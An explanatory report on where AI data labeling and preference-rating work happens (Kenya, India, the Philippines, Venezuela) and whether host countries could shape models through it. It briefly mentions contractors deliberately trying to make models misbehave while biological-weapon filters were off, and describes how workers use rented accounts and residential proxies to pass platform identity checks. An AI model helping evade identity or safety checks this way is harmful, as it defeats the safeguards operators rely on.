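# Data labeling and feedback work by country as a lever for AI governance

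## What data workers do, who employs them, and why their location might matter

Data workers are paid to produce, label, check and rate the data that companies use to train and test AI systems. AI developers and other technology companies seldom employ these workers themselves. They buy the work through intermediaries, and much of it is done in countries with low wages and many educated job seekers, including Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela.

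If developers need this labor, the countries where the workers are located, and the unions and associations that workers form there, might have some say in how developers build models. This possibility draws the most interest in alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people intend, because human ratings are one of its main tools. It raises the question of whether a host country, meaning the country where the worker is when doing the work, can improve working conditions. It also raises the question of whether better conditions would change the models, which they might not.

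### How a label or a rating enters training

One common task is outlining objects in images. In a photograph of a street, a worker traces the edge of each object and picks a label for it from the buyer's list. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) studied such work at one outsourcing firm in Argentina and on three online platforms in Venezuela, using 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. On one platform, the list for road scenes had dozens of labels, with separate entries for "police car" and "ambulance", and a single image could take an hour. The developer feeds the photographs to a model, which predicts a label for every part of each image. Software compares the predictions with the worker's outlines and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the model can outline objects in street photographs that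 nobody has labeled.

A model trained this way does not learn distinctions that the list of labels leaves out, however careful the workers are. One set of instructions for labeling road scenes classed a person sitting on a bench simply as a "pedestrian", and only a later update added a separate label for people lying down.

Labeling toxic text for a safety filter works the same way, except that the label depends on what a sentence means. On another of the platforms, workers read messages and chose between "Hate Speech" and "None". The instructions defined hate speech as an attack based on a "protected attribute", a notion from United States law. A worker named Gonzalo told Miceli and Posada that "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful under the client's rules, though a Latino would consider it hateful. Gonzalo also said that the client marks answers wrong when they differ from its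 view.

A developer uses many such labels to train a classifier, a model that reads a text and returns a score for each unwanted category. The developer can use the classifier to block a chatbot's outputs before they reach users, or to find and delete passages in training data before training starts. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built one for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and includes the choice of categories and the labeling instructions among the steps that success depends on. People have to read the material before a classifier can be trained on it. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes workers at Sama, an outsourcing firm with staff in Nairobi, handling violent content and depictions of child abuse to train ChatGPT's systems.

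Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is the task closest to alignment. The worker reads a user's request and two or more outputs and judges which is best, and that judgment is a preference rating. Ratings enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors:

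1. OpenAI's researchers wrote instructions on what makes an answer good. For the training data they told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed the order.
2. Workers wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
3. For some 33,000 prompts, workers ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst.
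4. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a worker would prefer. It can give a score to any answer, including answers that no worker has read.
5. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm pushed the language model toward answers with high scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its earlier behavior. Nobody rated anything at this stage.

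Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Developers have since changed the method, and some now get part of their ratings from models instead of people, which is known as AI feedback. But when workers train a scorer and the scorer trains the model, a habit that many raters share can still spread to answers that none of them read.

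Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this had happened with one of their own instructions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers had told raters to reward "epistemic humility". Raters may therefore have favored answers that hedge, and the reward model may have learned to favor them too. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

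The raters had less room to apply their personal views. OpenAI selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers when flagging sensitive text and comparing outputs, with a soft cutoff of 75% on each, and the researchers settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Even so, raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so something other than the instructions, whether judgment or inattention, decided many comparisons. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

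Instructions can change labels. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) reports significantly better annotations with improved instructions. Medical images usually have a correct label, but there is often no correct choice between two chatbot replies. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the effect of different instructions on raters, and ultimately on the model, needed more study.

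### Outsourcing firms and labor platforms

Buyers reach workers mainly through outsourcing firms and labor platforms. An outsourcing firm, also called a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, employs people, usually in an office, and sells their work. A labor platform hands out tasks online to people it usually treats as self-employed. *Where does AI come from* (2025), a case study across Europe, Africa and Latin America, makes much the same distinction between online marketplaces of one-person providers and firms that manage teams.

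The Argentine firm in Miceli and Posada's study, which they call Alamo, recruited around 400 young people from poor neighborhoods of Buenos Aires. It employed them directly, at a salary equivalent in 2019 to 1.70 US dollars an hour, the legal minimum. Workers had gained permanent staff contracts only after organizing for them. Clients provided the instructions. Some emailed a PDF, while the largest, an e-commerce corporation, wrote its instructions with Alamo's managers. A project manager and a team leader then briefed the workers, reviewers checked the results, and disagreements were passed back up through the same hierarchy. According to Miceli and Posada, workers' concerns hardly ever reached the client.

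The outsourcing firm formally sets the pay, but the buyer's price limits what the firm can offer. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), a report by SOMO, a Dutch research center on multinational companies, found that a single client can account for between 14% and 48% of an intermediary's revenue, while large buyers contract with several intermediaries at once and can shop around. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) describes large corporations splitting one dataset among several annotation companies, some of which pass some of the work to another company. A worker at the end of such a chain may have a formal employer but not know who the buyer is.

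Platform work has no team leader, and on the three Venezuelan platforms algorithms did most of the supervising. The platforms paid by the piece, and workers earned between 15 and 60 dollars a week, about 20 on average, far above a minimum wage that workers put at about one dollar a month in March 2021. Workers had to accumulate 5 to 12 dollars before withdrawing anything, and they lost the money if the platform banned them before then. Two of the platforms gave instructions only in English and the third offered faulty machine translations, so workers wrote Spanish guides for one another. They could not send comments to the client. Clients can have even more power on some crowdwork platforms, which let them keep work they have rejected, according to *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022).

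A single platform can involve several companies. Microsoft runs a system for small rating and labeling jobs called the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS). *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) explains that workers get into it through other companies, such as Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, which handle registration and payment. One Egyptian worker said Clickworker held the money for 39 days before sending it to PayPal. Workers in the same survey believed that their nationality lowered their rates, and one recalled that a group who complained together about a pay cut was banned. To turn such a complaint into a legal claim, workers would have to work out whether to bring it against the company that wrote the task, the one that ran the website or the one that sent the money.

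This is why the type of intermediary matters to a host country. An outsourcing firm has premises, managers and a payroll in the country, and a labor inspector can visit them. A platform may have nothing there except people working at home on laptops. Those workers can also move to another country. AFP (2025), the news agency, interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five platforms from Medellín, Colombia, at 5 to 25 US cents a task. Because Colombia is her host country, a better Venezuelan labor code would do little for her.

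Employment by a firm brings some protection. *Whose AI Dream* (2022), a study of annotation companies, lists pensions and insurance among the benefits that platforms lack, though it found that workers at these companies still worried about losing their jobs. Workers hired through an intermediary with an office may still lack a proper contract. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, found that many data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have short-term or per-task contracts, lack written terms and fall outside national labor law.

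### Content moderation and training work

Much of the evidence on working conditions comes from content moderation, a related job in which workers decide whether posts stay up on a live service such as Facebook. Their decisions change what users see that day, whereas training work changes a model, which may then answer millions of people who have never heard of the platform where the labels came from. Better pay might improve moderators' decisions about posts without any AI developer changing its instructions.

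Annotation and moderation are hard to separate in practice because the same companies sell both. Alamo did both for one e-commerce client. In one project, its workers reviewed posts that the client's model had flagged and confirmed or corrected each flag, so they were moderating posts and checking the model at the same time. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, that the association speaks for labelers, moderators and transcribers. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyan workers behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots.

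Content moderation and data labeling also raise similar legal questions. More than 140 former Facebook moderators in Nairobi have sued Meta and the outsourcing firm, according to *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, from the human rights institute IHRB. If a court rules that a foreign buyer owes duties to moderators employed by a local firm, labelers in the same building would have an obvious argument for the same treatment. Moderation cases are therefore good evidence on whether a host country can hold buyers to account, but they provide almost none on whether models change.

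### From a national rule to a model's behavior

The proposed lever works in three steps. First, a host country's rule or a union's demand changes what the work costs, the working conditions, or what the buyer must disclose. Second, that change alters the feedback workers give or the instructions they receive. Third, the altered feedback or instructions change how the model behaves.

Kinyua wants workers to know whom they are working for and what the technology is meant to do, and says she "might have better feedback" if buyers discussed it with them. If a law had required buyers to identify themselves and receive comments on their instructions, Gonzalo could have told his client that its definition of hate speech missed an attack on Latinos. The client could then have revised the definition, and the next filter would have caught the sentence. All of this is possible, but the law could only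 have required the client to identify itself and receive his comments.

Pay and job security work less directly, and evidence from Latin America weakens the case for the proposal. Miceli and Posada argue that poverty and dependence make workers obedient, and that workers with more power would help produce better data. Their interviews at Alamo are partly evidence against this. Workers there had salaries and permanent contracts, yet most said that when in doubt they would follow the client's interpretation, since the client knew what the system was for. An engineer at a German buyer defined noise in data as "what doesn't fit your guidelines". If buyers treat every departure from the instructions as an error, a more secure worker may simply follow the same instructions more accurately. Alamo's staff had few other job prospects, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that job security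 alone will not put workers' own judgment into a dataset.

Whether the lever works therefore depends on four tests.

1. Do developers depend on these workers? Large numbers of people doing data work somewhere in the world would not settle this. What counts is how much of the feedback behind current models comes from people in the host countries, and for which behaviors.

2. Can developers relocate the work or automate it? A rule that raises costs gives a buyer reasons to do both. SOMO argues that the digital nature of the work lets companies shift it across borders quickly, and buyers have plenty of places to send it: Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* cites SOMO's finding that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries.

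3. Can the host country enforce its rule? It needs a law that covers the worker, a defendant within reach of its courts and a government that wants to act. AFP reported in 2025 that Kenya had no law on data annotation, and SOMO notes that Google and Meta have denied in court that they are the workers' employer. Willingness is doubtful as well. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions, points out that Kenya's president has promised a million jobs through IT-enabled services and favors the growth of outsourcing firms. Unions face an obstacle of their own on platforms, where *CrowdWorkSheets* finds that anonymity and distance make collective action hard.

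4. Does the change reach the model? A pay rise, a court award or a counseling service can each be worth having and leave every rating as it was. To pass this test, a change in conditions or instructions has to alter the labels or ratings, survive the buyer's quality checks and show up in what the trained model does. The most direct evidence would come from training the same model twice, on ratings that workers gave under different conditions, and comparing its answers.

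## Counts and surveys of the workforce in the four countries

Official statistics do not show how many people do data work in Kenya, India or the Philippines. India's labor force survey classifies jobs using a 2015 list, and The Wire notes that the closest category, data entry clerks, also includes people who run photocopiers and embossing machines. The Philippines added questions on platform work to its Labor Force Survey in March 2025. *Profiling Platform Workers in the Philippines* (Jandoc, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers to describe Filipinos who had done paid tasks through an online platform in the previous two years, but that group includes delivery riders and drivers as well as people who work online. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) reports no known official database of data workers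 in Africa.

That leaves companies, journalists, unions and academics, who have each counted what they could see.

### Maps of the companies

Pidoux and colleagues built their map with the African Content Moderators Union between August 2024 and March 2025. They started from companies where union members had worked and collected office locations, staff numbers and clients from corporate websites. The members' knowledge helped the researchers follow firms that had changed their names. They identified 17 firms, ten of which now operate in Africa, across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, by Wangari and Vaidyanathan, reported on an earlier version of the map that covered 39 countries.

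The map is good evidence that buyers can find a supplier almost anywhere in Africa, but its employee counts are unreliable. It lists one firm, Africashore, with 3,047,956 employees, more than Walmart has worldwide. The figures of 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya appear to be the worldwide totals of their parent groups. Fairwork (2025) reports that Sama, the best known of the Kenyan employers, has just over 3,000 workers in Kenya.

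An office on the map may also do little data work, or call it something else. Union members told the researchers that outsourcing firms often describe all their work as call-center service, and that one "customer service representative" may answer customers, moderate posts and label data in the same job. The map leaves out most platform work. Two of the 17 firms, Sigma AI and Toloka AI, use African workers but have no local offices. Workers who answered the questionnaire also named Upwork and Remotasks, which are not on the map.

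SOMO started with the companies that buy data work and found that five large technology companies used at least 30 intermediaries. The true total is probably higher, since technology companies usually do not disclose their suppliers. Amazon had the most suppliers, 18, according to Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*. SOMO's March 2026 report also cites almost 500 data companies worldwide, a figure from the commercial business database Crunchbase that covers firms of any size with an entry there.

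Neither number measures how many people do the work. They matter more for relocation, because a buyer that already has 18 suppliers can drop one without finding a replacement. Buyers have plenty of choice in India alone, where ThePrint's *AI is creating lakhs of low-paying jobs in Gurugram, Noida* found more than 80 annotation companies on Clutch, a site that reviews business services.

### Estimates of how many people do the work

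Researchers first noticed Venezuela's data workers through website traffic. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Posada, who has since written a book on these workers, describes a conference in Paris that he dates to 2018. The German researcher Florian Schmidt presented an analysis there of visits to labeling platforms, based on rankings from Alexa, a service that estimated website traffic. Much of the traffic came from countries with large outsourcing industries, such as India and the Philippines, as earlier studies of online work would predict. A great deal also came from Venezuela, which Schmidt could not explain.

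The method needs no cooperation from the platforms, but estimating the number of workers from website visits takes further evidence. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), drawing on Schmidt's research, put the number of Venezuelans who had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, at about 200,000 by mid-2018. They made up 75% of each platform's workforce. The 200,000 would also include people who signed up but never earned anything.

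The 75% figure is out of date. Uber bought the owner of Spare5 in 2019 and restricted access to the platform. Its labelers moved in large numbers to Remotasks, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, which soon aimed a special pay program called Remotasks Plus at Venezuelans. Other labelers left Venezuela. The figure shows that one country in crisis could quickly come to supply most of a platform's labor, but it doesn't show how many Venezuelans do this work today.

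The most quoted recent number for India is at least 200,000 annotators in villages and small towns. *Rural India powers global AI models* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, attributes it to a US company, Scry AI, but does not explain how the company arrived at it. Scry AI also says these workers make up roughly half of the world's labeling workforce, which implies only about 400,000 people worldwide. Appen, a single labeling company, claims a crowd of over a million. Both can be right only if they define "worker" very differently, perhaps with Scry AI counting people who have regular work and Appen counting everyone who has ever registered.

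Older Indian estimates are much lower. FiftyTwo's *Human Touch* gives roughly 70,000 annotation workers in 2021. The Wire cites 2024 data from TeamLease, a staffing company, that add up to the same total: 50,000 freelancers on international platforms and 20,000 full-time annotators. That is about a third of Scry AI's figure for rural areas and small towns alone. Different definitions are a more likely explanation for the gap than growth, though growth may account for some of it. *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026), by New York Times reporters in The Star, says that Objectways, an annotation firm in the southern city of Karur, had hired 300 of its 2,600 employees in a single month. Many firms would have to grow at that pace to triple the national workforce in under two years. The figure of one million Indian workers, which also circulates, is a forecast by NASSCOM, the Indian technology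 industry's association, of the potential full-time and part-time workforce by 2030.

Philippine totals depend just as much on who counts as a data worker. Jandoc and colleagues list earlier estimates of between 250,000 and 1.5 million online freelancers, and 398,648 "web-based crowd workers" in 2022. These groups include programmers, designers and marketers. In August 2023, former employees told the Washington Post that at least 10,000 people in the country worked on Remotasks, according to Rappler's *PH labor inspectors so far unable to monitor Filipinos* (2023). They may have been well placed to know, but they were describing one platform at one time. The government could hardly check their figure. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Philippines Scale AI creating race to the bottom* quotes a passage from the same investigation in which the country's technology secretary called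 annotation an "informal sector". GIZ refers to tens of thousands of Filipinos who moderate content for Western platforms, but not all of that is training work.

There are only partial figures for Kenya. Sama has about 3,000 employees, and the Data Labelers Association, which speaks for Kenyan data workers, has 1,100 members. The association's vice president, Ephantus Kanyugi, said in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) that it had met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. If that is even roughly right, most Kenyan data workers do not belong to the association.

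Suppliers also have a reason to exaggerate the size of their workforce. BehanBox, an Indian news site, describes a practice called "labour hedging", in which vendors hire thousands of people for "ghost jobs" to look large enough to win contracts from technology companies. The recruits wait for weeks or months without pay. Many workers also use several platforms, so adding the platforms' figures together would count them more than once.

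None of these totals separates people who rate chatbot answers from people who outline cars, which is the most serious gap for alignment. Most of the Indian workers whom reporters met were labeling images and video. At Objectways, many annotate footage for a household robot. A manager there said that 200 people can process 70 hours of video a day, while clients send 1,000 hours. Keeping up would take nearly 2,900 people, more than the firm's entire staff. These clients do depend on human labor, but for machines that have to recognize objects such as a plate or a water bottle. Some Kenyans do work on chatbots. Edwin Mwaura, who has labeled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary employers see no value in having prompted the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is not known how many people share that experience.

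### Pay and conditions

WageIndicator, a Dutch foundation that compares wages across countries, and the Data Labelers Association surveyed Kenyan data workers in 2026 and received 57 complete responses. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $170) from their main platform or outsourcing firm, and men earned 26,107 shillings (about $200). Adjusted for hours, the earnings of 94% of the women and 72% of the men were at or above the minimum wage for similar jobs, although no minimum wage covers their own jobs.

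Far fewer earned a Living Tariff, WageIndicator's estimate of what self-employed people need to earn to cover their living costs and the costs of working, such as insurance, internet access and electricity. About two in ten men reached it, and no women did. Some men reported 229 paid hours in the month, and women did 20 hours of unpaid work on average. Unpaid work included administration, training and contact with potential clients.

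These numbers are not representative of Kenya as a whole. Participation was voluntary, the association helped distribute the questionnaire, and workers filled it in while Sama was laying off more than 1,000 people. Nine in ten respondents said they worried about their future, and the layoffs probably raised that share. The sample had roughly equal numbers of men and women, and it was so small that one person's answer shifts the result for their sex by three or four percentage points.

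Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire had more respondents, 81, but 78 of them were content moderators, most had worked for Sama and 67 were unemployed when they answered. Of the 58 who answered the question on salary, 34 had earned between $251 and $500 a month and 13 had earned less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. Of 63 people, 15 had contracts of under three months, 14 of them at Sama. Fifty-two of 63 said fear of reprisal for speaking up was a problem. That share is high even for a group of former employees, and it suggests that current staff may be holding something back when they answer surveys.

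Fairwork scores companies out of 10, with up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. When Sama invited Fairwork's researchers in 2023, they at first found no basis for giving it any points. Sama then supplied more evidence and made 24 commitments, and its score rose to 5. In the next assessment, which ended in October 2025, it fell to 3.

Fairwork had given points for promises in 2023, but this time gave them only for policies in force and commitments that had led to concrete improvements, so the results do not simply show that conditions got worse. It could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of the 24 promises. Contracts, which had often ended before a worker's project did, now lasted as long as the project. Sama lost its living-wage point because its calculation left out the cost of feeding dependents. Its minimum pay in Kenya, which it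 raised in August 2025, was 30,805 shillings a month, or $238.

Sama also refused the researchers access to its sites and would not allow a company-wide survey. They instead interviewed 32 workers found through unions, academics and social media. Fairwork withholds a point when it lacks evidence, so when a company that keeps researchers out scores low, it may be hiding poor conditions, or its conditions may be better than the score suggests.

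Appen was more open, and its site in Cavite, near Manila, is the closest Philippine equivalent to the Kenyan surveys. Fairwork (2025) received 129 valid survey responses there from a workforce of about 1,400 and interviewed 14 people. Appen's management emailed the invitation to all its workers, which widened the survey's reach but may have made some of them cautious. Workers earned 16,223 pesos a month, or $278. That was above the regional minimum wage, but only 5% said they never worried about covering their living costs, and 21% said they always worried. Fairwork gave Appen 4 out of 10.

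At two employers and in one small survey, across two countries, workers earned more than the legal minimum but less than they needed to live on. Enforcing the existing minimum wage would change little for these workers, but it could change a lot for platform workers, at least in the Philippines. People there reportedly earned $6 to $10 a day on Remotasks in 2023, and even the top of that range was just below the minimum wage in Metro Manila. David Suarez, the congressman who sponsored the labor department's budget, said inspectors had been unable to monitor these workers, perhaps because their employers were abroad.

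India has no published survey like these. The Centre for Development Studies, a research institute in Kerala, is studying the country's platform economy for the International Labour Organization, but the study covers platform work in general, including ride-hailing and food delivery. Evidence on annotation comes mainly from journalists' visits to firms. Objectways pays office staff $210 to $260 a month, which buys a fair amount in a small city like Karur. It pays freelancers $2.50 for each usable hour of video they record of themselves doing chores at home. NextWealth, which runs offices in small towns, pays $275 to $550 a month.

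Employees of the annotation firm Anolytics in Noida, outside Delhi, told ThePrint of harsher conditions, with pay of 10,000 to 15,000 rupees a month, a six-day week and a 30-minute lunch break that team leaders timed. One said that taking three days' leave in a row meant dismissal, which a sister company of Anolytics denied. These reports show how much conditions vary between Indian firms, but not which firm is typical.

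None of the surveys covered whether working conditions affect the labels, but Dias found a case in Brazil where they clearly did. Workers there checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen. They earned about 10 cents per item and checked 40 items an hour, which left 90 seconds for each, even when the claims concerned subjects as complicated as politics and floods. Under that pressure, and without adequate guidelines, workers often used ChatGPT to help classify the posts. Dias learned this from workers' online groups and direct interviews, which can't show how common the practice is. The case does show one way that low piece rates can alter data, because a model's judgment replaced the human judgment that the buyer paid for.

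### Workers on rented accounts

Platforms record where each account holder lives, but someone else may be doing the work. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers describe Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier, a Scale AI platform. Outlier pays local rates, so an account registered in Europe or North America earns far more than one in Kenya or India. One Indian offered the reporters access to his account for $25.

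A worker in Nairobi who wants European rates needs a resident of a European country to pass the identity check with a local phone number, an identity document and tax details. The worker then connects through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home in that country. Commercial VPNs also disguise a user's location, but platforms can recognize and block their IP addresses more easily than those of homes. The account holder and the worker split the pay.

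The reporters tested this twice. First, using a Spanish phone number, they let a man with a Kenyan number start opening an Outlier account in the name of an invented Spanish resident. They stopped when the platform asked for a photo ID. Then they advertised an account, offering the worker 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer with them. One had worked on a Canadian account and kept half the pay, and another said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters suspect that when Remotasks shut down in Kenya in March 2024, it left many experienced people with no legal way to do the same work.

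This reporting does not show how widespread the trade in accounts is. Some sellers were swindlers, including one whom the reporters paid $100 for an account that never came, and sellers have reason to exaggerate. Outlier told the reporters that it verifies identities and deactivates suspicious accounts, but did not answer directly when they asked whether it could be certain who did the work. According to MIT Technology Review, Venezuelans also bought and sold Appen accounts once new ones brought in almost no tasks.

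Even a modest trade of this kind makes the counts less reliable. Work done in Kenya appears in a platform's records as Spanish or Canadian, and a traffic analysis like Schmidt's would misplace it in the same way, because the proxy hides where the worker is connecting from. The trade also weakens the worker's legal position, because somebody who works under another person's name has no contract with the platform and would have to admit to breaking its rules to complain.

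This may also affect models. If, to find out what Canadians find offensive or helpful, a developer pays for Canadian raters, some of the answers may reflect what a person in Nairobi thinks a Canadian would say. Bird and Schepers did not investigate this, and the workers they spoke to mostly offered mathematics and science, where nationality should matter less.

### Buyers outside the United States

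SOMO's five buyers are all American, and most reporting on Kenya concerns American companies, but Chinese companies compete with them for workers. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* summarizes a 2025 investigation by the news outlet Rest of World, which found Chinese AI companies recruiting Kenyans, many of them students, to label large amounts of video. Workers were recruited over WhatsApp, had no contracts, and could earn as little as 700 shillings (about $5.42) for a shift of up to 12 hours. That is around half the daily equivalent of Sama's minimum monthly pay.

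The industry's buyers come from many countries. Appen's staff in Cavite serve clients in countries including the United States and China, and one annotator in Noida was labeling drones for a model meant for Qatar. Pidoux and colleagues found that most clients of African suppliers were in North America and Europe, but that some suppliers work for local companies, such as South Africa's Standard Bank.

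A wider range of buyers could give a host country more bargaining power, since it could turn to other buyers if American companies left. In Kenya, however, the Chinese companies offered less money and no paperwork, and a labor inspector acting on a complaint would have no office to visit or contract to read.

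## Developers' own records of how much human feedback they still use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still buys human feedback on a large scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives figures from the company's August 2026 risk report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges with its models. By comparison, OpenAI used about 40 contractors to build InstructGPT.

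Anthropic released these numbers to explain a security lapse. The filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on this traffic. The numbers are more believable than a supplier's headcount because a company gains nothing by exaggerating its own lapse. But they measure access and traffic, not training data, and do not show how many exchanges became preference ratings. The average is about 2,700 exchanges per person over eleven months, or eight a day. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and some were deliberately trying to make them misbehave.

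The figures have no breakdown by country. Outside vendors vetted the workers, and Anthropic admitted that many of those vendors screened them poorly. If Anthropic now demands stricter checks, work may shift from platforms to outsourcing firms with offices, which would help a host country's labor inspectors.

Anthropic also has a short section on crowd workers in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report it published with that model. ConductAtlas, a website that catalogs companies' policies, reproduces a passage that lists the workers' tasks as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The passage does not include any platform, country or rate of pay. In it, Anthropic promises fair pay and safe workplaces under standards written into its procurement contracts. ConductAtlas notes that the card does not disclose the standards, so a union in Nairobi, for example,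 could not use them to show that a supplier had violated them.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, lists human annotation among Anthropic's data sources, alongside web crawling, its own products, licensing and model-generated data. Anthropic adds that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback and bug reports, which cost it nothing. Neither disclosure shows how much of a model's behavior depends on paid raters, which a host country would need to know before trying to bargain.

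Developers' three main substitutes for ordinary raters are models that do the rating, programs that check answers, and specialists, many of whom are in richer countries.

### AI feedback guided by written principles

To replace a rater with a model, a developer first writes a principle, for example that an answer should not help someone hurt another person. The developer then gives a model the principle, a user's request and two possible answers, and the model picks the answer that fits the principle better. The developer trains a reward model on these picks, much as OpenAI did with workers' rankings. When Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI, it used a model to compare answers for harmlessness but still used people to compare them for helpfulness.

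Anthropic now has a longer document that it calls Claude's constitution, and it describes the later stages of training for Claude Opus 4.7 as an effort to align the model's behavior with the values in that document. The method works best where a safety judgment follows from a rule that can be written down, and it shifts influence from raters to the people who write the rules. Raters already had little influence, since OpenAI had selected its own partly for agreeing with its researchers.

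How well models do this work is easier to see at Skywork AI, a Chinese developer that has published its method in detail. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe how they trained a series of reward models on 26 million pairs of answers. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, checked the human-labeled portion. The process had two stages:

1. Annotators labeled a small set of pairs. A group of language models labeled more, with up to eight similar human-labeled pairs in front of them as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the models' labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for pairs like those it got wrong. They repeated this eight times.
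2. Software sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without any human labeling. It kept, relabeled or discarded them with the help of language models and the reward models from the first stage.

The researchers used the first-stage test to decide which pairs of answers to have labeled next. The reward model's predicted probability that people would prefer the answer they actually chose is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the model's score for that answer minus its score for the other. When p was 0.5 or lower, the model had failed to pick the preferred answer, and the researchers fetched eight similar pairs for labeling. When p was 0.75, they fetched two. One person's correction could therefore influence the labels on many pairs that the person never saw.

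This takes very little labor. The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, or around 100,000 in total. At an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, the annotations cost at most about $70,000. Liu and colleagues report the annotators' pace and cost but not where they lived.

The researchers also labeled a set of pairs again in four different ways and compared the results with their own human-verified labels:

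| Who labeled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Each percentage is the share of pairs on which a method chose the same answer as the verified label. A coin toss would score about 50%. The people who made the verified labels could use search engines and AI assistants, which favors the methods that combine people with models. The 93% therefore does not prove that the combination is right 93% of the time. The gap between people and models working separately is more informative. Models trailed people by 6 points on objective pairs, such as those about facts or code, and by 13 points on subjective ones.

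A separate comparison used outside benchmarks, which avoids some of this circularity. After eight rounds, reward models trained with a small amount of human guidance averaged 83 points, while a version in which models did all the new labeling rose only from 71 to about 74.

However, the value of human labels depended on the guidance and tools annotators had. When annotators saw only a conversation and two answers, as in much platform work, their labels raised the reward model's score by only 0.4 points. Written criteria for each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and AI assistants increased it to 3.2. The same annotators worked under all three conditions.

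The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and today's would probably do better on their own. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the newest ones at scale. Their data also leaves out much of what a host country might contribute. More than 95% of the pairs were in English, and annotators prioritized uncontroversial cases and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. The researchers acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

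### Where model judges miss cultural differences

*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) tested the kind of judgment that Skywork's annotators mostly set aside. The study recruited 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, including India and the Philippines but not Kenya or Venezuela. Each person read 31 short scenes in English and decided whether the AI showed a particular fault fully, partly or not at all. In one scene, a user blames an illness on *usog*, a Filipino folk belief. The AI rejects the explanation but agrees to help keep a log for a doctor, and the annotators had to decide whether this still encouraged a delusion.

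The 31 scenes covered 11 questions of this sort. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries on only one question. On four, the majority said yes in some countries and no in others. Majorities in the Philippines, Pakistan and Nigeria said the AI showed bias when it invoked a stereotype, while majorities elsewhere said it showed bias only partly or not at all.

Ayad and colleagues then gave the scenes to four models. Gemini 3 Flash, which they chose as a judge for both cost and accuracy, matched the human majority 67.7% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with Skywork's 63%, because the judge had three options instead of two and the scenes were different. The researchers conclude that the models tend toward one typical view and understate the differences between countries.

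The study is small, and one person changing their mind can change the majority in a group of five. A language model wrote the scenes and the reasons attached to each possible answer. The judges also agreed with people most often in countries where people agreed with one another, so part of the gap comes from disagreement within countries. Mukherji works for Centific, which runs the OneForma platform and has an interest in showing that human labels are needed. None of these problems explains away the differences between countries, but they make the size of the judges' error uncertain.

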